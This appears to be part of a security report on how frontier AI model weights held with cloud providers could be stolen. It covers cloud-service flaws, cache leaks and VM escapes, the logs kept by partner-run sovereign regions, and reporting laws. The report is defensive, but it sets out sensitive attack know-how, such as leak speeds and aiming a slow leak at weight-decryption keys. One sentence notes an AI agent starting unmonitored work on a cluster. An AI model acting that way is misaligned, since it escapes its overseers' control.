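Microsoft's statement about CosmosEscape has a similar weakness. The gateway regularly fetched primary keys, so a thief working from it could have produced much the same log entries as the gateway itself. A request from an outside machine would have been easier to spot. A thief who could run commands on the gateway might also have been able to read other customers' queries and results as they passed through, without making a separate request that Microsoft could log. In that case, access logs alone could not support Microsoft's firm statement that nobody accessed customer data, and Microsoft has not described any other evidence.

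AttachMe should have been the easiest of the four to investigate. An attachment connects one volume to one machine, and the two normally belong to the same customer. If Oracle kept a list of attachments showing both owners, it could have searched for those where the owners differed and checked whether any were legitimate. The volume's owner could not have run this search because, as Wiz explains, the record of the attachment was in the attacker's tenancy.

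### How much a clean search lowers the probability

A developer can estimate how much reassurance a clean search should give. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that someone used the flaw against the developer. Let *s* be the chance that the search would have found such a theft. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of theft is:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and the search missed it. The denominator is the chance that the search found nothing, whether or not a theft happened. The formula assumes that the search never flags innocent activity as theft.

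Suppose each of 1,000 developers had a 5 per cent chance of having suffered a theft, and 50 of them did. A search that catches 90 per cent of thefts finds 45 and misses five. The 950 developers who suffered no theft also get a clean result, so five of the 955 clean results are wrong, or about 0.5 per cent. A search that catches only 20 per cent misses 40 thefts, so 40 of the 990 clean results are wrong, or about 4 per cent, which is only slightly below the original estimate of 5 per cent.

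The four premises together determine *s*. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the search catches about 66 per cent of thefts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The table shows the chance of theft after a clean result, for two starting estimates of that chance.

| Thefts the search would catch | Starting chance of 5% | Starting chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no search | 5% | 20% |
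| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| 66% | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The starting chances are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often thieves use such flaws before researchers find them. A developer should use a higher starting chance for a flaw that was easy to exploit and open for a long time. Wiz called the ChaosDB method trivial, whereas Orca described Superglue as a complex process with several steps. A developer with frontier weights should also use a higher starting chance than an ordinary customer would, because it is a more attractive target.

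Short log retention can limit even a careful search. Microsoft turned on the notebook feature for new accounts from February 2021 and disabled it by 14 August, a period of up to 194 days. If Microsoft had kept only 90 days of the relevant records, its search could have covered at most 46 per cent of that period. Assuming a theft was equally likely on any day, a search that found no theft would lower an initial 5 per cent estimate of the chance of theft only to about 2.8 per cent. Microsoft's actual retention period could have been longer or shorter.

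If AWS's description of its Superglue search is accurate, a detection rate of around 90 per cent seems reasonable, though AWS has not published one. Oracle announced no search for AttachMe, so a developer has no reason to lower its starting estimate. Microsoft's public statements on Cosmos DB are between these two, but they lack the detail needed for a useful figure, as does its statement that it found no abuse of Actor tokens.

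An average detection rate can also obscure a search's failure to catch the thieves who matter most to an AI developer. Suppose a search catches the nine in ten thieves who are careless, but never the tenth, who imitates normal activity. The detection rate is 90 per cent, so the remaining chance of theft is about 0.5 per cent. All of that chance comes from the careful thief, who is also more likely to know what the weights are worth.

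Small risks add up over several flaws, as they do over several hosts. If a developer faced ten flaws, and each still had a 0.5 per cent chance of having led to theft after a clean search, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 per cent. At 4 per cent each, it would be about 34 per cent. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they may not be, because one group of thieves might know about several flaws.

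### What a developer can do after the announcement

A developer first has to hear about the flaw. Microsoft wrote to many ChaosDB customers, but the public accounts of the other three flaws mention no individual notices. InfoQ found that CosmosEscape had no number in the public vulnerability catalogue, and Wiz complained in 2022 that cloud flaws typically did not get one. A developer that watches only that catalogue could miss an announcement, so it also needs to follow the researchers who publish these findings.

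As soon as the developer learns of the flaw, it should save its own logs from every account that could reach the weights, before more entries expire. It can then compare reads of the weights with its records of server starts and training jobs. Even if the developer's logs missed the use of the flaw itself, they might have recorded a thief using a stolen password later.

The developer should also replace any credential that the flaw could have exposed, even if the provider found no sign of theft. In a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, Luttwak, whose team at Wiz found ChaosDB, called the flaw "a long-lasting secret". Disabling the notebooks did not stop a stolen primary key from working, so customers had to generate new keys. The developer should also replace any passwords stored in a database that an exposed key could open, because a thief could have copied them.

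A 4 per cent chance that someone has a password is a good reason to spend an afternoon replacing it. But a new key cannot recall weights that a thief has already copied, so a 4 per cent chance that someone has the weights may last for as long as the model is worth using. The developer can still protect the next model and plan safeguards without assuming that the current model's weights are secret.

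The developer can also ask the provider for a more specific answer than its public statement. After AttachMe, a developer could have sent Oracle a list of the volumes that had held weights and asked whether any machine outside the developer's tenancy had attached them. Oracle could have answered yes or no without revealing anything about other customers. The developer should ask when the flaw first appeared, how far back the logs go, how the provider recognised misuse and whether it searched every region. A provider that cannot say when the flaw appeared can still give strong assurance if its logs go back to the service's launch.

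If the provider won't answer, the developer can at least work out what a thief could have reached. For AttachMe, it would list the volumes in Oracle's cloud that were unattached or shareable before 10 June 2022 and check which of them held weights. For Superglue, it would check which buckets its Glue roles could read. Weights that the flaw could not have exposed need no further investigation. The developer can do this without anyone's log of past reads, but it does need a record of old permissions and disks, because the current settings may be different.

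Commenters quoted by InfoQ debated whether customers could have prevented CosmosEscape, and one argued that they could not, because the flaw was entirely in Microsoft's infrastructure. In 2021 Microsoft had told customers that a firewall gave them additional protection against ChaosDB, and Wiz agreed that a thief could not use a stolen key remotely if the database was closed to the internet. Such network restrictions would not have stopped CosmosEscape, because the gateway that the researchers took over also enforced them.

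Another commenter had long argued for keeping backups with a second provider. That protects against losing data, but for model weights it creates another copy to steal. Others debated whether companies would be safer running their own machines. One thought the companies' software would be at least as buggy and that most would fix it more slowly than a large cloud provider. Another replied that a typical private data centre does not open its management systems to the internet or share them with other customers.

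For stored copies, a developer can reduce the damage by encrypting the weights itself before writing them to a disk and keeping the key somewhere else. A thief who attached the disk could not then read the files. The developer could also delete boot volumes and backups it no longer needs.

The developer could also leave a decoy password on each disk. If a thief copied the disk and tried the password, the attempt would appear in the developer's sign-in log, even if the provider had no record of the copying. But a thief who wanted only the weights might never try the password.

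## Memory leaks and escapes on shared hosts

An attacker whose virtual machine runs on the same host as another customer's may be able to reach that customer's data without a flaw in the cloud's accounts or storage. In 2025 researchers at VU Amsterdam read a private key from a neighbouring virtual machine on Google's cloud, and Google's monitoring did not detect the attack. The data leaked at about one byte a second, which was fast enough to steal a key, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 30,000 years. An intruder who takes control of the host doesn't face that limit. None of the cases below involved the theft of model weights.

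### L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and AWS

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A hostile program can sometimes use those traces to infer data it has no permission to read. L1TF, a flaw in Intel processors that researchers discovered in January 2018, let a virtual machine read data in the cache of the processor core it was running on, even if the data belonged to another customer.

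Intel fixed L1TF in the hardware of newer processors. On older ones, cloud providers clear the cache at certain points and avoid running two customers' machines on one core at the same time. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues showed in *Rain* that these measures were not enough, because the hypervisor still uses the same core as the customer's machine. They found a common pattern in the hypervisor's code, which developers had considered harmless by itself, that an attacker could use to bring other customers' memory into the cache, where L1TF exposed it. The team named the combined attack L1TF Reloaded.

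The team rented whole hosts from AWS and Google through ordinary customer accounts and placed both the attacking and the victim machines on them. Both providers had agreed to the tests but did not reveal how their hypervisors worked. The team targeted a web server's private key, which a thief could use to impersonate the website.

On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. Finding the right place in memory took most of that time, and reading the key took less than half an hour. Ten further attempts on a heavily loaded host all succeeded. According to VUSec, the team's research group, the attack also revealed which other customers were on the host and what programs they were running.

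The team read about one byte a second on Google's machines, and roughly half of those bytes were wrong. Google attributed this to a defence it has not made public. The team could still confirm that it had the right key, because the key consists of two prime numbers and an error would almost certainly produce a number that is not prime. A thief copying model weights could not check for errors this way.

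On AWS, the same leak exposed only data about the host, including the presence of the two victim machines. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor cannot bring it into the cache by mistake. AWS told customers in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that their data was not at risk and that they did not need to do anything. Hertogh and colleagues did not check whether customers' data might remain elsewhere in the hypervisor, such as in the buffers it uses for disks and networks.

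Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. It then added a defence similar to AWS's on the affected processors. Both companies also installed the team's patch for the hypervisor.

Neither provider's monitoring detected the work during several months of development and testing, although Google had been watching for certain attacks of this type since 2018. An attack through the cache causes none of the errors that ordinary monitoring records, so neither the developer nor the provider would have a log entry, whatever their log settings.

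The attack works only on old processors. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors might use affected processors, as might 4 of Google's 20. Machines with the latest accelerators probably have newer processors. But researchers keep finding related flaws, including one in Intel processors in 2023 and another in AMD processors in 2025. In July 2026, Ubuntu's *USN-8595-2* (2026) announced patches for two more in AMD processors, without giving leak rates. One of these two flaws could let a local attacker read data left behind in the part of the processor that divides numbers.

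### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that exploits the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instructions a program will run next. Existing defences stopped a virtual machine from influencing these predictions for the core of the host's operating system, but did not fully protect QEMU, an open-source program that runs on the host and provides virtual machines with devices such as disks.

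The researchers read a disk-encryption key from QEMU's memory. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reported that the leak ran at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and that finding and reading the key took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. SC Media reported that it took under 13 minutes in total, that 98.7 per cent of the bytes were correct, and that the attack succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

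VMScape would probably leave as little trace as L1TF Reloaded, because it also exploits speculative execution and makes no request that software would log. It is less clear which clouds it threatened, because the researchers attacked an unmodified copy of QEMU and some large clouds use their own virtualisation software.

According to Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025), existing defences could deal with VMScape on Intel processors. AMD said that five generations of its processors might be affected and that it would help hypervisor companies and Linux developers add protection, according to a notice in MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*. Neither AWS nor Google appears to have said publicly whether VMScape affected its hypervisor. Ubuntu's *USN-7861-4* (2025) supplied a patch for the version of Linux that customers run on AWS, but the patch does not change AWS's hosts.

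EGI, a federation of European research clouds, rated VMSCAPE critical in *CRITICAL risk VMSCAPE virtualization escape vulnerability* (2025), although the vulnerability's severity score was only 6.5 out of 10. The security company Kaspersky, by contrast, thought a real attack unlikely and noted that AMD's memory encryption gives extra protection.

### How long a leak would take

The table compares the two measured speeds with a faster, hypothetical leak and with an ordinary network copy. It leaves out the time needed to find the data.

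| Speed | 32-byte key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte a second (L1TF Reloaded) | 32 seconds | About 32,000 years |
| 32 bytes a second (VMScape) | 1 second | About 990 years |
| 1 kilobyte a second (hypothetical) | 0.03 seconds | About 32 years |
| 10 gigabits a second (network copy from a captured host) | Almost no time | 13 minutes |

A thief could divide the work, because every machine serving a model holds the same weights. Copying a terabyte in 30 days at VMScape's speed would take about 12,000 simultaneous leaks, each on a host serving the model. If 1.3 per cent of the bytes were wrong, the copy would contain 13 billion wrong bytes unless the thief reread the data to correct them. Both attacks also read the host's main memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in its accelerators' memory.

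Small sets of weights are less safe. A 100-megabyte fine-tuning adapter would take 36 days to leak at VMScape's speed and just over a day at one kilobyte a second.

An attacker using a slow leak against a full-sized model would realistically target the key that decrypts the weights or the credential a server uses to fetch them. The attacker would still have to download the weight files. A data-access log can record that download, and a rule like Anthropic's against requests from unapproved network locations could block it.

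Replacing credentials frequently gives less protection than the 14-hour average for L1TF Reloaded might suggest. Most of those hours went on mapping the host's memory, which a thief could do before the server received its latest credential. The final read was short enough that a one-hour credential might still work when the thief obtained it.

### Escapes from virtual machines in 2026

In a host escape, a program inside a virtual machine takes control of the physical machine it runs on. The intruder can then read other customers' memory directly, unless confidential computing protects it, and copy weights as fast as the network allows.

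In 2026, researchers disclosed several serious flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux and the basis of AWS's and Google's own hypervisors. In March, a researcher with an Amazon email address reported a flaw that let a virtual machine crash its host or corrupt the host's memory, which could help an attacker escape the virtual machine (Openwall security mailing list, 2026). Januscape, disclosed in July, had been in Linux for 16 years and could give a virtual machine full control of its host. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) said that attackers were not known to have used the flaw, but that demonstration code was public.

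In August, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Zapscape, a similar flaw that had been in Linux since July 2020. Kim warned in *Zapscape* that someone who rented a single virtual machine on a public cloud could use it to take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. Kim demonstrated the escape on an emulated processor, not on a real cloud, but thought it would not be difficult to adapt.

Zapscape threatens hosts that offer nested virtualisation, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their own virtual machines. Disabling that feature also protects against Januscape, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*. Only the provider can install the permanent fix for both flaws, an updated version of Linux on the host.

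On 7 August, Google Cloud's *GCP-2026-052* (2026) described a flaw, probably Zapscape, in the same part of KVM and told customers they did not need to do anything for managed Compute Engine machines. Customers cannot inspect the hosts to confirm they are safe.

An escape is more likely than a cache leak to leave a record. The demonstration code for the March flaw made the host's operating system report memory errors, and newer versions of Linux also issued a warning. A provider that collected these messages from all its hosts might notice an attempt, but its engineers could also mistake the messages for an ordinary fault. An intruder who succeeded could erase the logs on the host, so the provider would need a copy on another system. The developer might see only that its virtual machine had restarted, or nothing at all.

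### The NVIDIA container escape

A container is a lighter way to separate programs than a virtual machine, because all the containers on a machine share one operating system. Companies often run AI models in containers and use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect them to the machine's GPUs. In May 2025, Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit that let a hostile container take full control of the machine it ran on.

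According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the toolkit ran a setup program with full privileges before each container started. That program accepted settings from the container's own files, so whoever prepared the container could make the program run their code. The flaw affected every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 and had a severity score of 9 out of 10. NVIDIA disclosed it on 15 July and fixed it in the next version. Customers who could not update immediately could turn off the affected setup step. CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July but rated the technical impact "total", according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

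Wiz was most concerned about managed AI services that run different customers' containers on the same GPU machine, where an intruder could steal every customer's models. Wiz demonstrated the escape without copying any models. It had earlier used similar flaws to reach customers' data at two smaller cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

If the provider gives each customer a separate virtual machine, a container escape gets an intruder only into the virtual machine that holds the container. AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a bulletin about flaws in other container software, explains that AWS does not rely on containers to separate customers. The intruder would also need a flaw like Zapscape to reach another customer on such a cloud.

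An escape within a developer's own virtual machine could still expose its weights. If an employee ran an untested container beside a model server, an attacker who escaped it could read the model's files and memory. The developer would be better placed than the provider to notice, because its security tools could record the setup program loading an unfamiliar file. Wiz did not report what its demonstration left in the machine's logs.

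### Renting the whole machine

All these attacks start from a hostile program on the same machine as the target. A developer that rents an entire machine shares it with no other customers, so a stranger cannot attack from a neighbouring virtual machine. Large models already make this arrangement more likely, because a model that needs all eight accelerators in a machine leaves none for other customers.

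AWS and Google rent out whole hosts, and they told Hertogh and colleagues that these use the same hardware and software as their shared hosts. The only difference is which virtual machines the provider places on them. Renting a whole host therefore removes other customers' virtual machines but leaves any hypervisor flaws and any access the provider's staff have. It also does not protect against flaws in other cloud services. Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* (2026) describes one in Compute Engine that let users copy disk data without permission until Google fixed it in August 2026.

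A developer that rents whole hosts only for its largest models gets less protection than one that rents them for everything, because the keys to the weights may be on much smaller machines, such as one that installs software or issues credentials to model servers. In the VU Amsterdam tests, each victim machine used 2 of the host's 96 virtual processors, so a full host could have held 48 machines of that size. The machine holding the credential that unlocks the weights could therefore share its host with dozens of others, even if the model servers share theirs with none. Since slow leaks mainly threaten keys, moving these small machines to a host of their own may do more good than isolating the model servers, and should cost far less.

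Smaller models may also share a machine with other customers' workloads. A model that fits on one accelerator in an eight-accelerator machine leaves seven that the provider could rent to others. In a managed service, the provider decides which workloads share a machine, so Anthropic, for example, would have to ask AWS whether the machines that run Claude on Bedrock do anything else.

Sole use of a machine also does not protect a developer from hostile code that the developer itself runs. Such code could come from a downloaded model, or from an AI agent that has started work nobody is monitoring, as happened on one of Anthropic's clusters. The developer would need to keep these programs off the hosts that hold its weights and keys.

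The VU Amsterdam team placed both machines on one host, but customers of a shared cloud do not normally choose their neighbours. A thief looking for a particular developer's key would first have to get a virtual machine onto the host that developer was using. That makes a targeted theft harder, but a thief willing to steal from any customer could start with whoever was on the same host.

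## Sovereign clouds run by national partners

In a partner-operated region, another company, usually a national one, runs a large cloud provider's technology instead of the provider itself. Governments ask for this because it keeps foreign authorities and foreign engineers away from their data. It can also keep the provider from seeing the logs, so if a developer's weights were copied from the region, the developer would depend on the local operator to notice and report it. Some local operators run their own checks that could make theft harder. None of the cases below involves a known theft of weights.

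### Why governments ask for local operators

The main worry in Europe is that American law lets a US court or agency order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. Airbus is moving 70 of its most critical applications from AWS to Scaleway, a French cloud company, to protect sensitive data from such laws, according to *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

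Governments also fear losing access to services they rely on. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, described a wave of European Union and British measures to support local technology, which came as the United States showed it could use an AI "kill switch". A cloud region that local staff can run alone should keep working if the foreign provider has to withdraw.

China requires cloud operators to hold a licence. Microsoft says that 21Vianet, which runs its cloud there, obtained a newly required licence in August 2017.

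All of these reasons concern customers' data or access to a service. An American model developer has a different interest, because the local authorities are a foreign government to it. A design that protects a French ministry from an American court would give French administrators control of an American company's weights.

### Licensed operators in China

Azure in China is physically separate from the rest of Azure. According to Microsoft, Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, a subsidiary of 21Vianet, independently operates and sells it. Similarly, Sinnet runs AWS's Beijing region and NWCD runs its Ningxia region. A business that rents machines from Azure in China signs its contract with 21Vianet, so it would have to ask 21Vianet about a suspicious read.

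It is less clear whether Microsoft's own staff can still access customer data. On the Chinese cloud's documentation site, Microsoft says that its operations and support staff have no access by default, but get temporary access when a support case requires it, under policies that Microsoft audits. Microsoft may have carried this text over from its global documentation. If the text is accurate for China, Microsoft has some records of staff access there. Otherwise, 21Vianet may be the only company with such records.

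The operator, 21Vianet, also answers to Chinese authorities. Microsoft says that an assessor authorised by the Ministry of Public Security rated Azure in China at Level 3 of the national cybersecurity scheme, and that 21Vianet can suspend websites whose owners fail to register with the local police within 30 days. Neither fact shows that the authorities have ever asked for a customer's stored files. But a developer with weights there would have to plan for the possibility that only 21Vianet would receive a lawful order to copy them.

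### European partner companies

Three European companies were set up to run American cloud technology under local control. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's technology in France. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, uses Microsoft's technology for the German public sector. S3NS, a joint venture between Google and the defence company Thales, runs PREMI3NS, a version of Google Cloud, in France.

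S3NS is the clearest example of how such a region works. On 17 December 2025, its cloud offering, PREMI3NS, received SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for trusted clouds. PREMI3NS had to meet 276 requirements to qualify, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). Only S3NS employees operate it, in data centres in France, and Thales fully controls S3NS, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*.

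Google still writes the software, but it cannot install updates by itself. S3NS first sends each one to a "quarantine" environment that holds no customer data, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Automated tools take the program apart, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS, which also has access to Google's source code, then decides whether to install the update.

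The local partner controls the identity system and the master encryption keys, according to Google Cloud. It also combines logs from its most sensitive systems with those from the rest of the region and searches them for anomalies. S3NS's own security centre and a second one at Thales both monitor the region.

Google's standard operators have no direct access to the region. Anything that passes between Google and the region goes through a "Boundary Proxy", where the partner reviews and approves it. The security teams that check staff access on Google's ordinary cloud would see this region's records only if the partner sent them. The proxy controls the region's link with Google. It is not described as checking all traffic to customers or the internet, so it might not stop a thief from sending weights out another way.

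Thales and Google are building a second region of this kind in Germany. Aviation Defence Universe, a trade publication, reported that the region was available in preview and that the companies expected a full launch by the end of 2026.

Microsoft also sells sovereign services without a partner. On 20 October 2026 it expanded them with disconnected operation, locally run AI, customer-held encryption keys and European oversight of operators' access, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). The oversight will help only if the European overseers can understand the commands they are watching, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts could not.

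### AWS's European subsidiary

AWS kept its European Sovereign Cloud in-house. The cloud opened in January 2026 with a region in Brandenburg, Germany, under a new parent company with three German subsidiaries. According to AWS's *Design approach*, one subsidiary employs the operators, another owns the infrastructure and the third holds the certificates that prove the services are genuine. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described the cloud as run completely by Europeans but still under the overall control of Amazon in the United States.

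Customers' contracts restrict who can run the region. AWS (2025) promises that everyone who operates it is employed by an AWS company registered in the EU, is an EU resident or citizen, and works from within the EU. It also says that staff elsewhere have no technical means of accessing customers' content.

AWS's global teams still develop the software. The European staff control the systems it runs on and have independent access to a replica of the source code, according to Amazon. AWS's design document does not describe a second review of every update like the one at S3NS. An error or hostile change that got past AWS's global reviewers would therefore be more likely to reach this region than the French one.

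A dedicated European security centre monitors the region, but some information still goes to AWS's global teams. AWS says that operational data, such as internal system metrics, may leave the EU for purposes that include "security functions". Customers' files must stay in the EU, along with the names, labels and permissions that customers attach to them. If a terabyte of weights left a storage system, an analyst on one of those teams might see the rise in traffic but be unable to tell whose files had moved.

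A developer that rented machines in this region could still collect its own logs. It would need new accounts, because the region has a separate identity system and AWS's ordinary accounts do not work there. Log collection set up for its other accounts would not cover the region. But customers may move their own data out of the EU, so a developer in California could have its storage logs sent there.

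The region can also run by itself. According to heise's *Amazon's EU Cloud*, Germany's cybersecurity agency had not tested this when the region opened. On 24 October 2026, AWS ran the region without its global private network in an exercise planned to last several hours, and reported that the exercise succeeded. During a real disconnection, the European security centre would probably have to detect a theft without help from the global teams.

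For the first audit report on the region, a SOC 2 Type 1, outside auditors assessed whether AWS had designed and put in place suitable controls, according to AWS. That type of report covers a single date, so it is weak evidence of how well staff follow the controls over a year.

### Who holds the logs

The table shows who would have the records of a theft from the provider's layers. "Presumably" marks an inference from who operates the region.

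| Region | Who employs the administrators | Who installs updates | Who holds the security logs | What the original provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in China | 21Vianet's subsidiary | Presumably 21Vianet | Presumably 21Vianet | Unclear |
| PREMI3NS in France | S3NS | S3NS, after quarantine | S3NS, with monitoring by Thales | Only what S3NS approves |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A German subsidiary of AWS | AWS staff in the EU | AWS's European security centre | Some operational data |

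Neither Google nor AWS mentions sending these logs to the developer of a hosted model when describing its design. AWS promises to notify customers of security incidents, but a developer whose model AWS serves through Bedrock may not count as a customer and would then need a separate promise.

### Closed models in sovereign regions

The best-known plan to bring a closed frontier model to a partner-run cloud is OpenAI for Germany, which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 with a launch planned for 2026 (SAP, 2025). It would give employees in German government and public administration access to OpenAI's technology through Delos Cloud.

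Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Azure "as the platform for Delos Cloud will power this". This suggests that the models would run on Delos's machines, which would need a copy of OpenAI's weights. But the statement doesn't rule out Delos forwarding prompts to a Microsoft data centre without receiving the weights. Officials' prompts would then leave the cloud meant to contain them, which would defeat much of its purpose.

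On ordinary Azure, Microsoft runs the software that loads OpenAI's weights. If the weights move to Delos, a German operator might hold the log of reads, and Microsoft might have to ask the operator for it before telling OpenAI anything.

The copying is easier to establish for AWS's European cloud, but the models there are less sensitive. The region serves Google's Gemma 4 and does not route requests to other regions, according to AWS's *Gemma 4 31B*, so the weights must be in Brandenburg. Google publishes those weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them.

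In May 2026 AWS announced more models for the region. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, listed Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Nova 2 Lite is closed, but Amazon owns both the model and the cloud, so none of the listed models would put another company's secret weights in the region.

Thales said that Vertex AI, the Google platform that serves Gemini and Claude elsewhere, would arrive at S3NS from the third quarter of 2026, but this did not establish which models would come with it. PREMI3NS is a standalone region, so running a closed model there would require a local copy of its weights. The weights would presumably enter through the Boundary Proxy, so S3NS would at least have a record of when they arrived.

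Anthropic's weights are already going into other organisations' buildings by a different route, through AWS AI Factories, which are clusters of machines that AWS installs and operates in a customer's own data centre. AWS began offering Claude through them on 2 December 2026. The models answer prompts on those machines, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), so the machines must hold the weights. Several government agencies in a national AI programme can share one AI Factory. American agencies already had Claude in a separate government cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced a Claude Gov model for the Secret region of that cloud.

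An AI Factory reverses the roles in a partner-run cloud. The local customer supplies the space and power, while AWS manages the machines. AWS would therefore still hold the records of its own systems, but the customer's guards and technicians would be closest to the hardware. AWS says that its newest Nitro system prevents operators from accessing the accelerators, but physical theft of a server is a separate threat.

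Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". This statement doesn't show whether those requirements include a log of reads, access to the customer's door records or an alert when a machine goes offline.

### More scrutiny, fewer witnesses

Local operation most plausibly lowers the risk of attacks through the provider's own software and staff. A harmful program that got past Google's code review would still have to pass a second company's checks to run at S3NS. S3NS also has fewer people to watch, with nearly 200 employees, and could lose its qualification from the French agency ANSSI. ANSSI requires annual audits and a full review every three years, and its rules cover where administrators work and which workstations they use.

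Those checks have limits. S3NS handles updates to about five million system components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so people cannot read them all. The quarantine environment also contains no customer data, so a program that acted only when it found a very large model file might behave normally there.

A sovereign region usually adds a copy of the weights instead of replacing one, so it can raise the overall risk of theft even if the local operator is the most secure host. In the earlier example, three equally secure hosts had a combined 3 per cent chance of a theft in a year. Adding a local operator twice as safe as each of them would raise the total to about 3.5 per cent, while replacing one of them with that operator would lower it to about 2.5 per cent.

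For a developer to learn of a theft, the operator has to notice it and the news has to reach the developer. An operator with better monitoring could therefore still leave the developer knowing less if it reports a smaller share of what it finds. As a hypothetical example, if an ordinary provider noticed half of all thefts and reported 90 per cent of those, the developer would hear of 45 per cent. If a local operator noticed 80 per cent but reported only half of those, the developer would hear of 40 per cent. If the local operator instead reported 90 per cent of what it found, the developer would hear of 72 per cent.

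The developer can improve the second step without weakening the protection the government wants. It could ask for a log that records reads of its weight files but contains no prompts or answers. A partner like S3NS already reviews what leaves its region and could approve such a log. The developer could also tell the operator which files hold weights and when servers should load them. S3NS writes its own detection scenarios, so it could add one for reads of those files that don't match a server start.

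Better logs would not let the developer withdraw its model. AWS designed its European cloud to operate "independently and indefinitely" without infrastructure outside the EU, and a partner-run region has a similar purpose. If relations between the developer's country and the host country broke down, that independence could keep the service running while preventing the developer from deleting its weights or checking who was copying them.

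## What laws and contracts require a cloud provider to log and report

A developer that stores its model weights with a cloud provider may need the provider's logs to detect a theft, but no law discussed here gives the developer a right to see them. AI laws place duties on the company that trained the model, while the EU's cloud security rules require the cloud provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. A contract could require the provider to share its logs, but frontier developers' negotiated contracts with cloud companies are not public.

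### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. Developers can meet those duties by following the Code of Practice, but they may also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

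The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to protecting a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. It exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the measures include:

- "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device outside the developer's management
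- decryption only into "non-persistent memory", which does not keep its contents
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits on who can enter data centres, with regular inspections

Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends.

A developer that rents machines can build most of the registry itself. But on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, Anthropic would need AWS to tell it where the copies of its weights are. AWS would also need to tell it about crash dumps, because one that saved decrypted weights to disk would conflict with the rule on memory. The Code therefore gives a developer good reason to ask its host for records, but does not require the host to supply them.

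Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The duty also applies if they suspect a breach "with reasonable likelihood". The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to stored weights, so signatories do not have to show that anyone took a copy.

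The Code states that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but the Code's list of security measures sets no minimum retention period for access logs. A developer could follow the list and still discover a theft after the access logs from that week had been deleted.

### California's SB 53

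California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, also applies to developers. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

California requires frontier AI developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

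However, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a complete frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground until someone was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a separate ground for reporting, but a fall in the developer's share price would not count as property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that has signed the EU Code might therefore have to report a theft to the EU within five days but never to its home state.

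According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, members of the public can also report incidents, so a cloud engineer who knew of one could use the same channel. The state's annual report gives only anonymised totals, so other developers would be unlikely to learn from it about a theft at a host they shared.

### NIS2 and the cloud providers

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive. In October 2024 the European Commission adopted a regulation that sets out what it requires of cloud and data centre companies. "Where appropriate", their logs must cover:

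- network traffic in and out
- all privileged access, and what administrators did with it
- access to backup files
- physical entry to facilities
- each time someone starts, stops or pauses a log

An investigator who suspected that someone had copied model weights from a host machine would want almost exactly these records. Providers must also synchronise their clocks so that they can match events across systems. But they choose how long to keep the logs, and they may leave out items they consider inappropriate if they document why.

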